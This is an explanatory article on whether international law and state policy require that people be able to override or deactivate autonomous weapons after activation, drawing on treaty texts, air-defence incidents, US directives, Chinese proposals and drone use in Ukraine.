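# Must humans be able to override or deactivate an autonomous weapon after activation?

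## What an override is, and how older weapons were stopped or limited

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. Examples range from old, simple naval mines that explode when a hull touches them to recent, expensive drones that circle for hours until they detect an enemy radar. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether a person must still be able to stop such a weapon after activation, or whether it is enough to restrict the weapon beforehand and build in a way for it to end its own operation.

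Activation is the last human act needed before the weapon can select and strike a target by itself. It can come after launch, as when an operator flies a drone to its search area and only then switches on its automatic targeting. An override is a human act after activation that stops or redirects a particular engagement. An operator who steers a drone away from a bus has overridden it, but the drone may still strike something else. Deactivation ends the weapon's ability to engage any target. Human supervision, often called being "on the loop", means that a person watches the weapon operate and can intervene.

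Other restraints work without human supervision. Self-deactivation is a built-in mechanism that automatically makes a weapon harmless after a set time or event. Self-destruction and self-neutralization have the same purpose. Limits set in advance are restrictions that the user or designer places on targets, duration, area and number of strikes before activation.

People arguing about "control" often confuse three requirements: that a person can stop the weapon, that the weapon stops itself, and that limits set in advance confine it. A weapon can meet one without meeting the others. For example, a landmine whose battery dies after a month stops itself, but nobody can stop it before then.

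International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Its rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, and the rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. States have held most of their discussions about whether autonomous weapons need their own rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts has worked on the subject there since 2017.

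### The duty to cancel an attack

The legal case for an override starts with Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would probably be excessive.

On one reading, this duty presupposes the ability to carry it out, since nobody can cancel an attack by a weapon that takes no further orders. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, leans this way. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, treats an attack by an autonomous weapon as beginning when a person activates it. On that view, the weapon's later search is part of the attack, and the duty to cancel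 applies throughout. The ICRC also holds that instructions issued beforehand are not a sufficient precaution on their own, because the duty to cancel continues after the attack has begun. It wants users to be able to deactivate the weapon in time.

However, Jensen (2020) points out in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that some attacks, such as a missile launch or a shot from a field gun, cannot be cancelled once they are under way. The article quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two analysts of military technology, who say that the essence of a projectile weapon since the first thrown rock has been "the inability to suspend and abort the attack after launch". Nobody supposes that Article 57 outlawed artillery, so the counterargument is that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack binds fully until launch, and after that only as far as the weapon allows.

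This reply depends on the word "feasible", which appears in the ICRC's statement of the matching rule of customary law but not in Article 57(2)(b). Under the customary rule, attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. Treaties that define "feasible" take it to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military and humanitarian ones. The phrase "becomes apparent" also supports the reply, because if a weapon sends no information back, nothing about its target becomes apparent to anyone, and the duty may never arise.

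According to the ICRC, whether a precaution is feasible depends on all the weapons the attacker could have used, not only the one chosen. Using an autonomous weapon therefore doesn't excuse an attacker from taking a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. If another weapon would have let a person intervene before the strike and so reduced the harm to civilians, the rules may require the attacker to use it.

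Jensen takes the comparison with shells only part of the way. The article argues that the law requires no human judgement in selecting targets, but that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from the weapon itself. Both sides therefore accept that something must be able to call off the attack, but they disagree about whether it may be software.

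Both readings are harder to apply to a weapon that searches for hours. A howitzer shell may be in the air for forty seconds. The gunner has chosen the target, and little about it will change in that time. A loitering munition, an expendable drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into, may stay up for nine hours. If it selects its own targets, the person who launches it does not know which object it will hit, or where. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, point out that much can change around such a weapon after activation, and contrast it with air defence guns, which stay fixed beside what they protect.

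The comparison with the shell is much weaker for a flight of nine hours. It relied on nobody being able to do better, and with a camera and a radio link somebody can. The opposite reading is also only partly right. If the weapon strikes only air defence radars, its target will rarely stop being military during the flight, since such radars are military by nature. But the people nearby can change. A radar truck that stood alone in a field at dawn may be beside a clinic at noon, and the user can respond only if they can see this.

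Article 57(2)(b) seems to support, at most, a conditional duty. If a weapon that a person can call off is available and would do the job, the attacker may have to choose it. Such a duty would not ban every weapon without an override, and it leaves open what should happen when jamming cuts the operator's link to the weapon.

### Mines that had to end their own operation

States first dealt with the problem at sea. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covered automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It forbade navies to lay unanchored mines unless they were built to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo once it had missed its target.

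In each case the trigger was a loss of control over where the weapon was or what it would hit. The negotiators asked for a mechanism inside the weapon that would take effect at that point, rather than a means of recalling it. Self-deactivation follows the same logic, and the CCW set numerical standards for it almost ninety years later.

The convention set much weaker rules for anchored mines that stayed on their moorings. Warring states promised to do their utmost to make these mines harmless within a limited time. If they stopped watching a minefield, they had to notify shipowners of the danger zone, but only as soon as military needs allowed. Governments that did not yet have mines of the approved design promised to convert their stock as soon as possible, with no deadline.

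The convention also had little legal force, because it applied only if every belligerent in a war was a party to it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a later article on the treaty's history, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It also does not effectively cover modern influence mines, which respond to a passing ship without contact. The article does credit the convention with influencing the customary law of sea mines. The convention is evidence of what governments thought reasonable, but weaker evidence that it restrained them.

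*Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW's protocol on landmines and booby-traps, is strictest about mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. It distinguishes three mechanisms. Self-destruction destroys the munition. In self-neutralization, an automatic device makes the munition inoperable. In self-deactivation, the munition becomes inoperable because a component such as a battery irreversibly runs out, which is a narrower meaning than the term has in general use.

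The protocol's Technical Annex requires at least 90% of activated remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

In a field of 1,000 mines, these limits allow up to 100 to survive the thirtieth day and at most 1 to still function at day 120. If 100 do survive, the back-up must disable at least 99 of them. The annex sets no limit for the ninety days in between, so a farmer who enters the field in the third month could face as many as 100 live mines even if the design standard is met. During the first month all 1,000 may be live, and the protocol does not require that anyone be able to switch them off.

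Anti-personnel mines laid by hand may lack these mechanisms if the army places them inside a marked perimeter, posts soldiers to monitor it, keeps civilians out with a fence or similar barrier, and clears the mines before abandoning the area. A guarded, restricted area takes the place of a mechanism inside the weapon. The rule for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines is looser still. They need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up, but only "to the extent feasible", and the annex sets no failure rates for them.

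Most governments soon decided that this was not enough for weapons that target people. In 1997 they adopted a treaty that bans all anti-personnel mines, however reliably the mines destroy themselves, but does not ban anti-vehicle mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions drew a similar line. It exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Self-deactivation therefore helped make these weapons, which are aimed at vehicles, acceptable, but it was not enough to exempt anti-personnel mines. Whether a weapon targeted people or vehicles seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it could deactivate itself.

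### Harpy and Harop

Unlike a mine, the Harpy loitering munition searches for its target. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned arms maker, developed it to destroy air defence radars. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous" and as a "Fire and Forget" weapon. IAI also advertises that a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is.

The Harpy is a drone that launches from a canister on a truck or ship and flies to a loitering area its user has designated. There its seeker detects radio emissions and compares them with preset frequencies. If one matches, the drone homes in on the source and destroys it without immediate supervision by an operator. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, list a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours. They relied on public material, much of it from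 manufacturers, and warn that they cannot know which autonomous features armed forces actually use.

Users can program the Harpy NG, a model first shown in 2016, to attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area if no radar transmits. The evidence on the original Harpy is weaker. Weapons Parade, a website about military equipment, reports that it destroys itself when its fuel runs out, and that it breaks off an attack and resumes circling if the radar stops transmitting. If that is right, the crew of the targeted radar can interrupt an attack by switching the radar off. The side that launched the Harpy had no comparable means until IAI developed a data link as an upgrade.

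Harpy therefore has limits set in advance (the frequencies and the loitering area) and can end its own operation, but the basic design has no override. It is also a test case for Jensen's suggestion that a weapon might use evidence it gathers itself to cancel an attack. A Harpy that turns away from a silent radar has aborted an attack, but it did so because it lost the signal, and that process cannot detect a clinic next to the radar.

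Harop shows that Harpy's lack of an override was a design choice. IAI developed Harop from Harpy and, according to Airforce Technology, unveiled it in February 2009. An operator can direct Harop through a camera and a data link and call off its attack. Artificial Weapons' *Harop*, an unsigned reference page, adds that the weapon can attack again after an abort, that it has a fully autonomous mode, and that its users can recover it if no suitable radar appears. The smaller Mini Harpy, from 2019, combines features of both weapons. *Israel Aerospace Industries unveils 'Mini Harpy,' its new loitering munition*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that operators keep control until the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage.

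The same company thus sells radar-hunting drones both with and without an override. That makes it hard to argue that intervention is never feasible with this type of weapon, though a link that works over a test range may fail when an enemy jams it.

### Phalanx, Patriot and the seconds available

Humans have supervised autonomous weapons longest in air defence. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems. One of the best known systems is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships against missiles. It engages an object only if the object is approaching, its predicted path will hit the ship, and its speed is within a preset range, which the crew can adjust.

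In supervised mode the system fires without an operator's approval, but an operator watches and can abort. SIPRI found little public information on the rules navies follow, but assumes that guns of this kind normally run in this mode because they are the last line of defence.

How long the operator has depends on how far away the radar detects the missile. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers roughly 300 metres a second, so it arrives 20 seconds after being detected at 6 kilometres, or 10 seconds after being detected at 3 kilometres. The gun must open fire before then, which leaves the operator even less time to notice a mistake, understand it and press a button. According to SIPRI, the British missile system Rapier takes 6 seconds from detection to launch. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* calls this level of control a time-restricted veto.

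Active protection systems, which shield armoured vehicles by shooting at incoming rockets, do not allow even that veto. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. Stopping one fired from within 10 metres requires a reaction time of half a millisecond. No person can override a particular shot that quickly, but the crew can still deactivate the whole system. On an uncrewed vehicle, Israel's Trophy system reportedly shuts itself down when it loses contact with its remote operator. The 1907 rule for drifting mines also required them to become harmless after loss of control, but allowed up to an hour.

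Operators can also have a veto and not use it. Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system whose crews can either approve each launch or supervise automatic fire. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as an incoming missile, killing both crew. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In both cases, the soldiers supervising the system failed to stop the engagement in time. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. An operator with that training has little reason to intervene when the screen shows a missile and there are only seconds to decide.

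An earlier disaster involved the opposite error. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, took it for a descending warplane. SIPRI concludes that supervision guarantees nothing by itself, and can cause problems of its own when training is poor or the display is too complex to read in an emergency. These cases count against treating an override as sufficient, but they are weaker evidence against requiring one, since a crew that fails to use it in one engagement may use it in the next.

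According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, with mines as the main exception. Treaties have never made this practice a general rule. For more than a century, the law has allowed some weapons that nobody can recall, sometimes on condition that they disable themselves.

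## The positions taken from 2012 to 2023

Between 2012 and 2023, governments, campaigners, lawyers and the Red Cross set out what people should be able to do with an autonomous weapon after activating it. Nearly all wrote about human "control" or "judgement", but only some meant that a person must be able to stop the weapon.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, is an internal policy that binds the American armed forces. The department replaced it in January 2023 with a revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions require weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither defines "appropriate", and a commander arguably already exercises judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon.

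In 2012 the US Department of Defense required autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that could not do so had to "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input before continuing the engagement". The 2023 version of the directive adds limits on geographic area and other operational constraints. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), an annotated guide to the 2023 directive, he concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

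A weapon can comply with this rule without a live link to its operator. For example, a commander might send a radar-hunting drone, with its radio switched off, to search a box ten kilometres wide for forty minutes. Onboard software checks the drone's position and the clock, and flies it into the ground if it leaves the box or runs out of time. This complies because the rule allows the weapon either to terminate or to ask the operator, and only asking needs a radio.

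The rule therefore requires limits set in advance and a weapon that stops itself when it exceeds them, but it does not require that a person be able to stop it. The limits are whatever the commander intends, so nine hours over half a province could qualify. If an ambulance drives into the permitted area in the twentieth minute, the rule does not require the drone to stop, because the drone is still within the area and time its commander intended.

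The 2012 directive had a separate rule for lost communications, but it covered only semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was aboard an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft and lost its link, it must not select and engage new targets by itself, as an autonomous weapon would. It could still attack a target the operator had already selected, so the rule didn't preserve an override. For example, if an operator marked a tank and the link then failed, the drone could fly on and hit the tank even though nobody could call it off.

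The 2023 version omits that sentence, but the change is smaller than it looks. In 2012, a weapon that fell outside the rule generally needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version requires the same kind of approval for most weapons with an autonomous mode, and a drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed would have such a mode. In both versions, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

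Both versions also require "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". This requirement concerns the design of the controls and doesn't specify that the procedures must work after launch, so a crew that can disarm a missile on its launcher, but not in the air, still has a clear procedure for deactivating it.

The department comes closest to a general requirement for deactivation in the ethical principles for AI that it adopted in 2020 and wrote into the 2023 directive. One of them, headed "Governable", calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It does not specify whether a person or software does the deactivating. It covers only weapons that behave in unintended ways, not those that work as designed after circumstances have changed.

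An override does make approval easier. The department defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Such weapons are exempt from the senior review if they attack only equipment and defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks. In 2012 this exemption covered weapons at crewed bases or aboard crewed platforms, where, as Scharre points out, people were close enough to shut a malfunctioning weapon down by hand. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that operators supervise remotely over a network, and to the defence of uncrewed vehicles.

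This seems to conflict with the directive's own definitions. Operators must be able to intervene even when a supervised weapon fails, and the department lists jamming among the causes of failure. A distant operator probably could not intervene once an enemy had cut the connection.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against weapons it considers unacceptable, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" but did not at first ask for an override. Its *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) uses the example of sensor-fused munitions, artillery shells whose sensors search a patch of ground for something like the heat of a vehicle engine. The commander positions the search area shortly before firing. The munition then strikes the first object that matches, and nobody can influence which one it is.

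Article 36 held that humans exercised control over such weapons through the target profile, the search area and the length of time the weapon operates alone. But it warned that a tractor or a school bus might match the heat profile, and that manufacturers' claims of greater sophistication could lead armies to let weapons run over ever wider areas and for longer. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2014) called on states to make meaningful human control an explicit legal requirement.

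Two years later, Article 36 (2016) explicitly included intervention among the elements of such control. It said that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, its user should have accurate information, and somebody should be accountable. People should also make a timely judgement before activating the weapon, with "a potential for timely intervention" afterwards. For a weapon that operates over a longer period, some capacity to stop it "may be necessary", because information goes out of date as people enter and leave the area, and because commanders change their minds. Article 36 also reads the duty to cancel attacks in Article 57(2)(b) as calling for a capacity to do so. It seems to hold that limits set in advance always matter, and that a human power to stop the weapon becomes more important as those limits get looser.

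A companion paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), goes further towards letting machines stop a weapon. It calls for some feature that allows timely intervention "by either another system, process, or human", where "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to days. A person can't intervene within picoseconds, yet the paper also says that the key is to ensure that people are capable of action and intervention. The two statements are consistent if people must be able to intervene somewhere in the whole process, including maintenance and planning, while software may handle interventions that are too fast for them. On that reading, a weapon that stops itself could satisfy the requirement for timely intervention.

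Roff and Moyes are stricter about starting an attack than about stopping one. Under their rule, a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to after a new legal judgement. A drone carrying four bombs would have to wait for an order between attacks, while a drone that destroys itself on its first target would be unaffected. But Roff and Moyes concede that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, and that the law does not specify how far apart these may be. An army could therefore describe the use of all four bombs as a single attack.

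Scholars also disagree about whether humans can control a weapon if they cannot intervene after activating it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey on which human control declines over five levels. At the fourth level, a program selects and engages targets while a supervisor can override it and abort the attack. At the fifth, people define the program's goals during planning or activation, but they lose control because they take no further part and cannot override the attack.

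By contrast, Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that people can exercise control entirely before launch. NATO's doctrine divides targeting into six phases, from analysing the commander's goals, through choosing targets and weapons, to assessing the results. Planners apply the law throughout. For Roorda, the central decision is the one after which people can no longer influence the violence. That decision is the launch for a machine that searches for tanks by itself, but it comes some time after launch for a cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight.

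Whoever makes this decision must expect the weapon's effects to be lawful, given how the situation might change before it strikes. If they are not convinced, they can shorten the mission, shrink the area, restrict the targets, set up a perimeter to keep people out, use another weapon or cancel. Roorda holds that the law requires lawful results, whether they come from the weapon's own abilities or from how people use it. This view includes only one of the three requirements, that people confine the weapon in advance.

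*Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog that does not represent the organisation's policy, goes further. It argues that software is itself a means of human control because people write it, even if nobody can watch the weapon or intervene while it operates. On this view, the choice is between a decision made live and one made earlier and encoded. A reader objected that programmers cannot anticipate what a learning machine might learn. The reply was that developers would have to restrict beforehand what it could learn, but it left open whether they must foresee each change in behaviour or only keep the behaviour within acceptable bounds.

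Roorda is right that much of the control over any weapon comes before launch. But the argument shows only that people can use some weapons lawfully without an override. It doesn't show that a commander who could keep a link to the weapon is allowed to give it up, and Roorda's list of precautions includes choosing other means. Roorda and Article 36 also disagree less than they seem to. Both would accept a brief attack in a small, well-understood area with a weapon that can't be recalled. For a long search, Article 36 would probably add a way to stop the weapon, while Roorda would shorten the search or not launch.

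### China's five features

In 2018 China proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in which the absence of an off switch is one of five features. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, quotes the list:

- Lethality, which China later explained as a sufficient lethal payload.
- Autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
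- Impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started.
- Indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Four years later, China (2022) used almost the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and suggested that states consider a ban on systems with all five characteristics. It called other systems "acceptable" if they are always under human control, which includes people being able to suspend them at any time.

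If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban covers almost nothing. An old anti-personnel mine is lethal, works without human control, cannot be switched off from a distance, and explodes whether a child or a soldier steps on it. But it is outside the ban because it doesn't learn. Nobody can recall the basic Harpy either, but it attacks only radars that match its settings, and there is no sign that it learns. Phalanx is outside the ban because its crew can turn it off. A manufacturer could even exempt a machine with all five features by adding an off switch, however indiscriminately the machine killed.

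The fourth feature is also a problem because customary law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so a weapon that met China's definition would be illegal anyway. Armies would also have little use for one. Roorda sees no compelling reason for a state to develop a weapon it could not control.

In its 2022 paper, China introduced the features with the phrase "should include but not limited to", which suggests that states could add more. But if a weapon must have every feature on the list, each addition makes the class smaller. If any one feature were enough, the class would be too broad, because lethality alone would outlaw rifles. Requiring only lethality, autonomy and impossibility of termination would probably widen the class enough to include the basic Harpy and many mines.

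The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* also reads the five features as cumulative, and concludes that any system that lacks even one may use autonomy if human involvement is "appropriate". On this reading, the basic Harpy is neither unacceptable, because it discriminates between targets and does not learn, nor acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. If China applied its description of acceptable systems strictly, it would require an override for every weapon outside the ban, which is more than Directive 3000.09 requires.

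China justified a ban on this narrow class by saying that weapons with all five features "clearly have anti-human characteristics and significant humanitarian risks". It modelled the ban on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows armies to use lasers for other purposes. China also wanted discussion of the two categories to stay within the GGE's mandate. These are coherent reasons for beginning with the worst cases. A narrow ban would also place few limits on China, which Article 36 had named in 2013, along with the United States, Russia, Israel and Britain, among the states that might be developing more autonomous weapons. This may have been a motive, but China did not give it as a reason.

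According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the Geneva talks, seven European states, including France and Germany, wanted to outlaw lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulate the rest by ensuring appropriate human control. This test is simpler than China's cumulative list, but "completely" also sets a high threshold, because an officer who chooses a Harpy's search area and launch time has exercised some control over it.

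### Limits on time and place

In June 2020 SIPRI and the ICRC published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Vincent Boulanin and three co-authors. It sorts the means of controlling an autonomous weapon into three kinds. Controls on the weapon's parameters include fail-safe mechanisms and restrictions on its targets, its effects, and the time and area in which it operates. Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon, either by limiting its use to places without civilians or by excluding them with fences and warnings. Controls through human-machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene. A built-in timer that shuts the weapon down belongs to the first kind, and an override belongs to the third.

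The first two kinds can partly replace the third, because a supervisor is there to notice changes, and tight limits leave less time and space for them. Suppose a commander has checked that there are no civilians within 10 kilometres of a small search area. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs ten minutes to cover that distance. If the weapon shuts itself down after eight minutes, a car coming from outside the checked zone at that speed cannot arrive in time, so the commander does not need to watch for one.

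If the weapon runs for an hour, the commander must know about every car within 60 kilometres. That radius is six times the original 10 kilometres, so the area to check is 36 times as large. A time limit can therefore replace live supervision for a few minutes but not for a nine-hour flight. Even the short limit doesn't protect a family in a cellar whom the first check missed. The difficulty of the check also depends on the terrain. Article 36 notes that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a smaller area on land.

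The ICRC (2021) adopted these limits in its formal position but did not accept them as a replacement for supervision. It recommended binding rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended a combination of limits on targets, on duration, area and scale, and on the situations of use. It also asked for rules to ensure that people supervise these weapons effectively and are capable of "timely intervention and deactivation". It did not separately ask that the weapons stop themselves.

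It wants both because they depend on each other. Limits on time and area help users follow what is happening and keep intervention practical. Without these limits, users might not recognise that they should suspend an attack or be able to do so in time.

The ICRC drew support from current practice, in which people supervise almost all autonomous weapons. But most of these weapons operate autonomously only for short periods, and many are fixed in place. Current practice is therefore good evidence that an override is feasible for a ship's gun, but much weaker evidence for a drone far behind enemy lines. The ICRC lists, among the military attractions of autonomy, the ability to continue an attack when communications fail. A strict requirement for timely deactivation would remove much of that attraction. It would also apply to the sensor-fused shells that Article 36 described, which the ICRC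 counts among existing autonomous weapons. The ICRC left such cases open, saying it looked forward to working out with states exactly what the rules would cover.

### The common ground in Geneva

The GGE could adopt only what all its members would accept. Its 2019 report set out eleven guiding principles, which the parties to the CCW adopted that year. None of them requires an override or self-deactivation. The closest one provides that interaction between humans and machines may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and should ensure compliance with the law. How much interaction a weapon needs depends on the circumstances and the weapon. The ICRC could cite this principle to support live supervision, and Roorda could cite it to support careful planning before launch.

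By 2022 the members were considering options from a new treaty to no further legal measures, according to the GGE's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States submitted a joint set of principles and good practices that repeated the flexible formula on human-machine interaction and called for accountability through a responsible chain of human command. An officer can be accountable for a weapon without being able to communicate with it after launch, so neither provision by itself imposes any of the three requirements.

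The GGE's 2023 report was more concrete. It recommended that states, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and that they train its operators. These measures do not include an override or self-deactivation. The members agreed to recommend setting limits in advance, but the words "where necessary" left each government to decide when to do so.

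## Jamming in Ukraine and drones that cannot be called back

In 2023, the year the GGE recommended limits "where necessary", Ukrainian developers began building drones that could finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots. According to Trench Art's *The Tech Took Years To Get Here* (2026), the work began in the middle of that year in response to Russian jamming.

Most of the drones were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that carry explosives. A pilot steers them using live video from an onboard camera. An FPV drone needs two radio links, one to carry the pilot's commands and another to send back video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. If the noise drowns out the commands, the drone stops responding, and if it drowns out the video, the pilot cannot see where the drone is going. In both cases, the drone will probably crash or miss.

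The command link usually fails near the end of the flight, because armies put jammers beside the things they want to protect. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 9 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from a jammer. If it flies to within 100 metres of the jammer, the jamming it receives becomes 100 times as strong, while the pilot's signal weakens by about a sixth. Trees and buildings may also block the pilot's signal as the drone dives. Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but by late 2024, according to The Christian Science Monitor, they were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles.

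### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone to its target during the last part of its flight, with or without a radio link. *In Ukraine, a New Arsenal of Killer A.I. Drones Is Being Born* (Chivers, 2025) describes a test of Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other firms' drones. The pilot placed a cursor over a moving car on the screen, locked on and let go of the controls. The drone tracked the car and dived at it, and the pilot took back control just before impact. Terminal guidance can therefore allow an override as long as the radio link works.

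In 2025, Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones sent to hit a building in Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. For the third attempt, the crew used a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. They checked the building against a map, locked on and released the drone. It lost contact with the crew as it descended but still hit the building. If a civilian had appeared at the door in those last seconds, the crew could not have called off the strike.

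By 2026 Ukraine was also using terminal guidance on larger drones. Schmidt's operation supplies the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone with a two-metre wingspan and, according to Janes (2026), a range of more than 200 kilometres. The table below combines the Janes figure for the Hornet, hit rates that The Christian Science Monitor took from a Reuters interview, and Chivers's figures for Bumblebee, Underdog and X-Drone, another Ukrainian company.

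| What the figure describes | Figure | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV attacks that hit, most units | 30–50% | July 2024 | Ukrainian official |
| FPV attacks that hit, new pilots | As low as 10% | July 2024 | Ukrainian official |
| FPV attacks that would hit with AI | About 80% | July 2024 | Forecast by the same official |
| Bumblebee direct hits with terminal guidance | Over 70% | 2025 | Manufacturer's claim |
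| Underdog's lock-on distance | 400 m at first, then 2,000 m | Summer 2025 | Manufacturer's claim |
| Underdog modules delivered | Over 50,000 | End of 2025 | Manufacturer's claim |
| X-Drone's AI-equipped weapons delivered | Over 30,000 | Late 2025 | Manufacturer's claim |
| Hornets launched at targets in Russia | Over 10,000 in three months | September 2026 | Unnamed defence source |

The official blamed the low hit rates mainly on jamming but did not say how many drones were lost to it. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, which relays a November 2025 Reuters report, mentions only "thousands" of crashes. Each side was making millions of drones a year at the time.

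It is also hard to tell how much terminal guidance helps. The 80% was a forecast, and the 70% comes from a sales pamphlet and may leave out drones that crashed before they could lock on. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* cites a claim that the software makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. If those operators had been hitting 10% of the time, they would now hit at most 40% of the time, half of what the official predicted.

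Pilots' accounts are mixed. One told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without the software. Another, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. Technicians who spoke to Chivers considered AI-enhanced weapons less accurate than drones under skilled human control. But even a skilled pilot cannot control a drone after losing the link, so less accurate software can still be worth having.

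### Who picks the target

A drone that completes a strike on a target its operator has chosen is not an autonomous weapon, because a person identified and selected the target. Many weapons that nobody can call back are therefore outside the debate on autonomous weapons. Completing such strikes is the best documented use of AI in Ukraine's drones, and Russia has the technology too. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study from November, reports that Russian drones and missiles can lock on automatically and continue after losing contact with their operators.

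A long-range drone that flies a programmed route to fixed coordinates isn't an autonomous weapon either. Both sides jam satellite navigation, so some of these drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored images of the terrain. Ukrainian units use a module of this kind from Vermeer, an American company. It can't be jammed because it neither sends nor receives signals. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching images of the ground in the 1980s.

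But software for the final approach can turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon. X-Drone trained its software to recognise oil tanks, because a narrow miss after a 500-kilometre flight wastes the mission. If the software only corrects the path to a tank that planners picked, a person has still chosen the target. But the software is selecting targets if the drone would strike another tank when that one is gone, although someone watching the explosion couldn't tell which had happened.

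A drone that searches an area and picks its own target is an autonomous weapon. The strongest evidence that one has killed people comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone was one of about six that carried cameras but no antennas. Investigators believe an operator programmed each drone to fly to a particular place, where its software looked for something it had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank.

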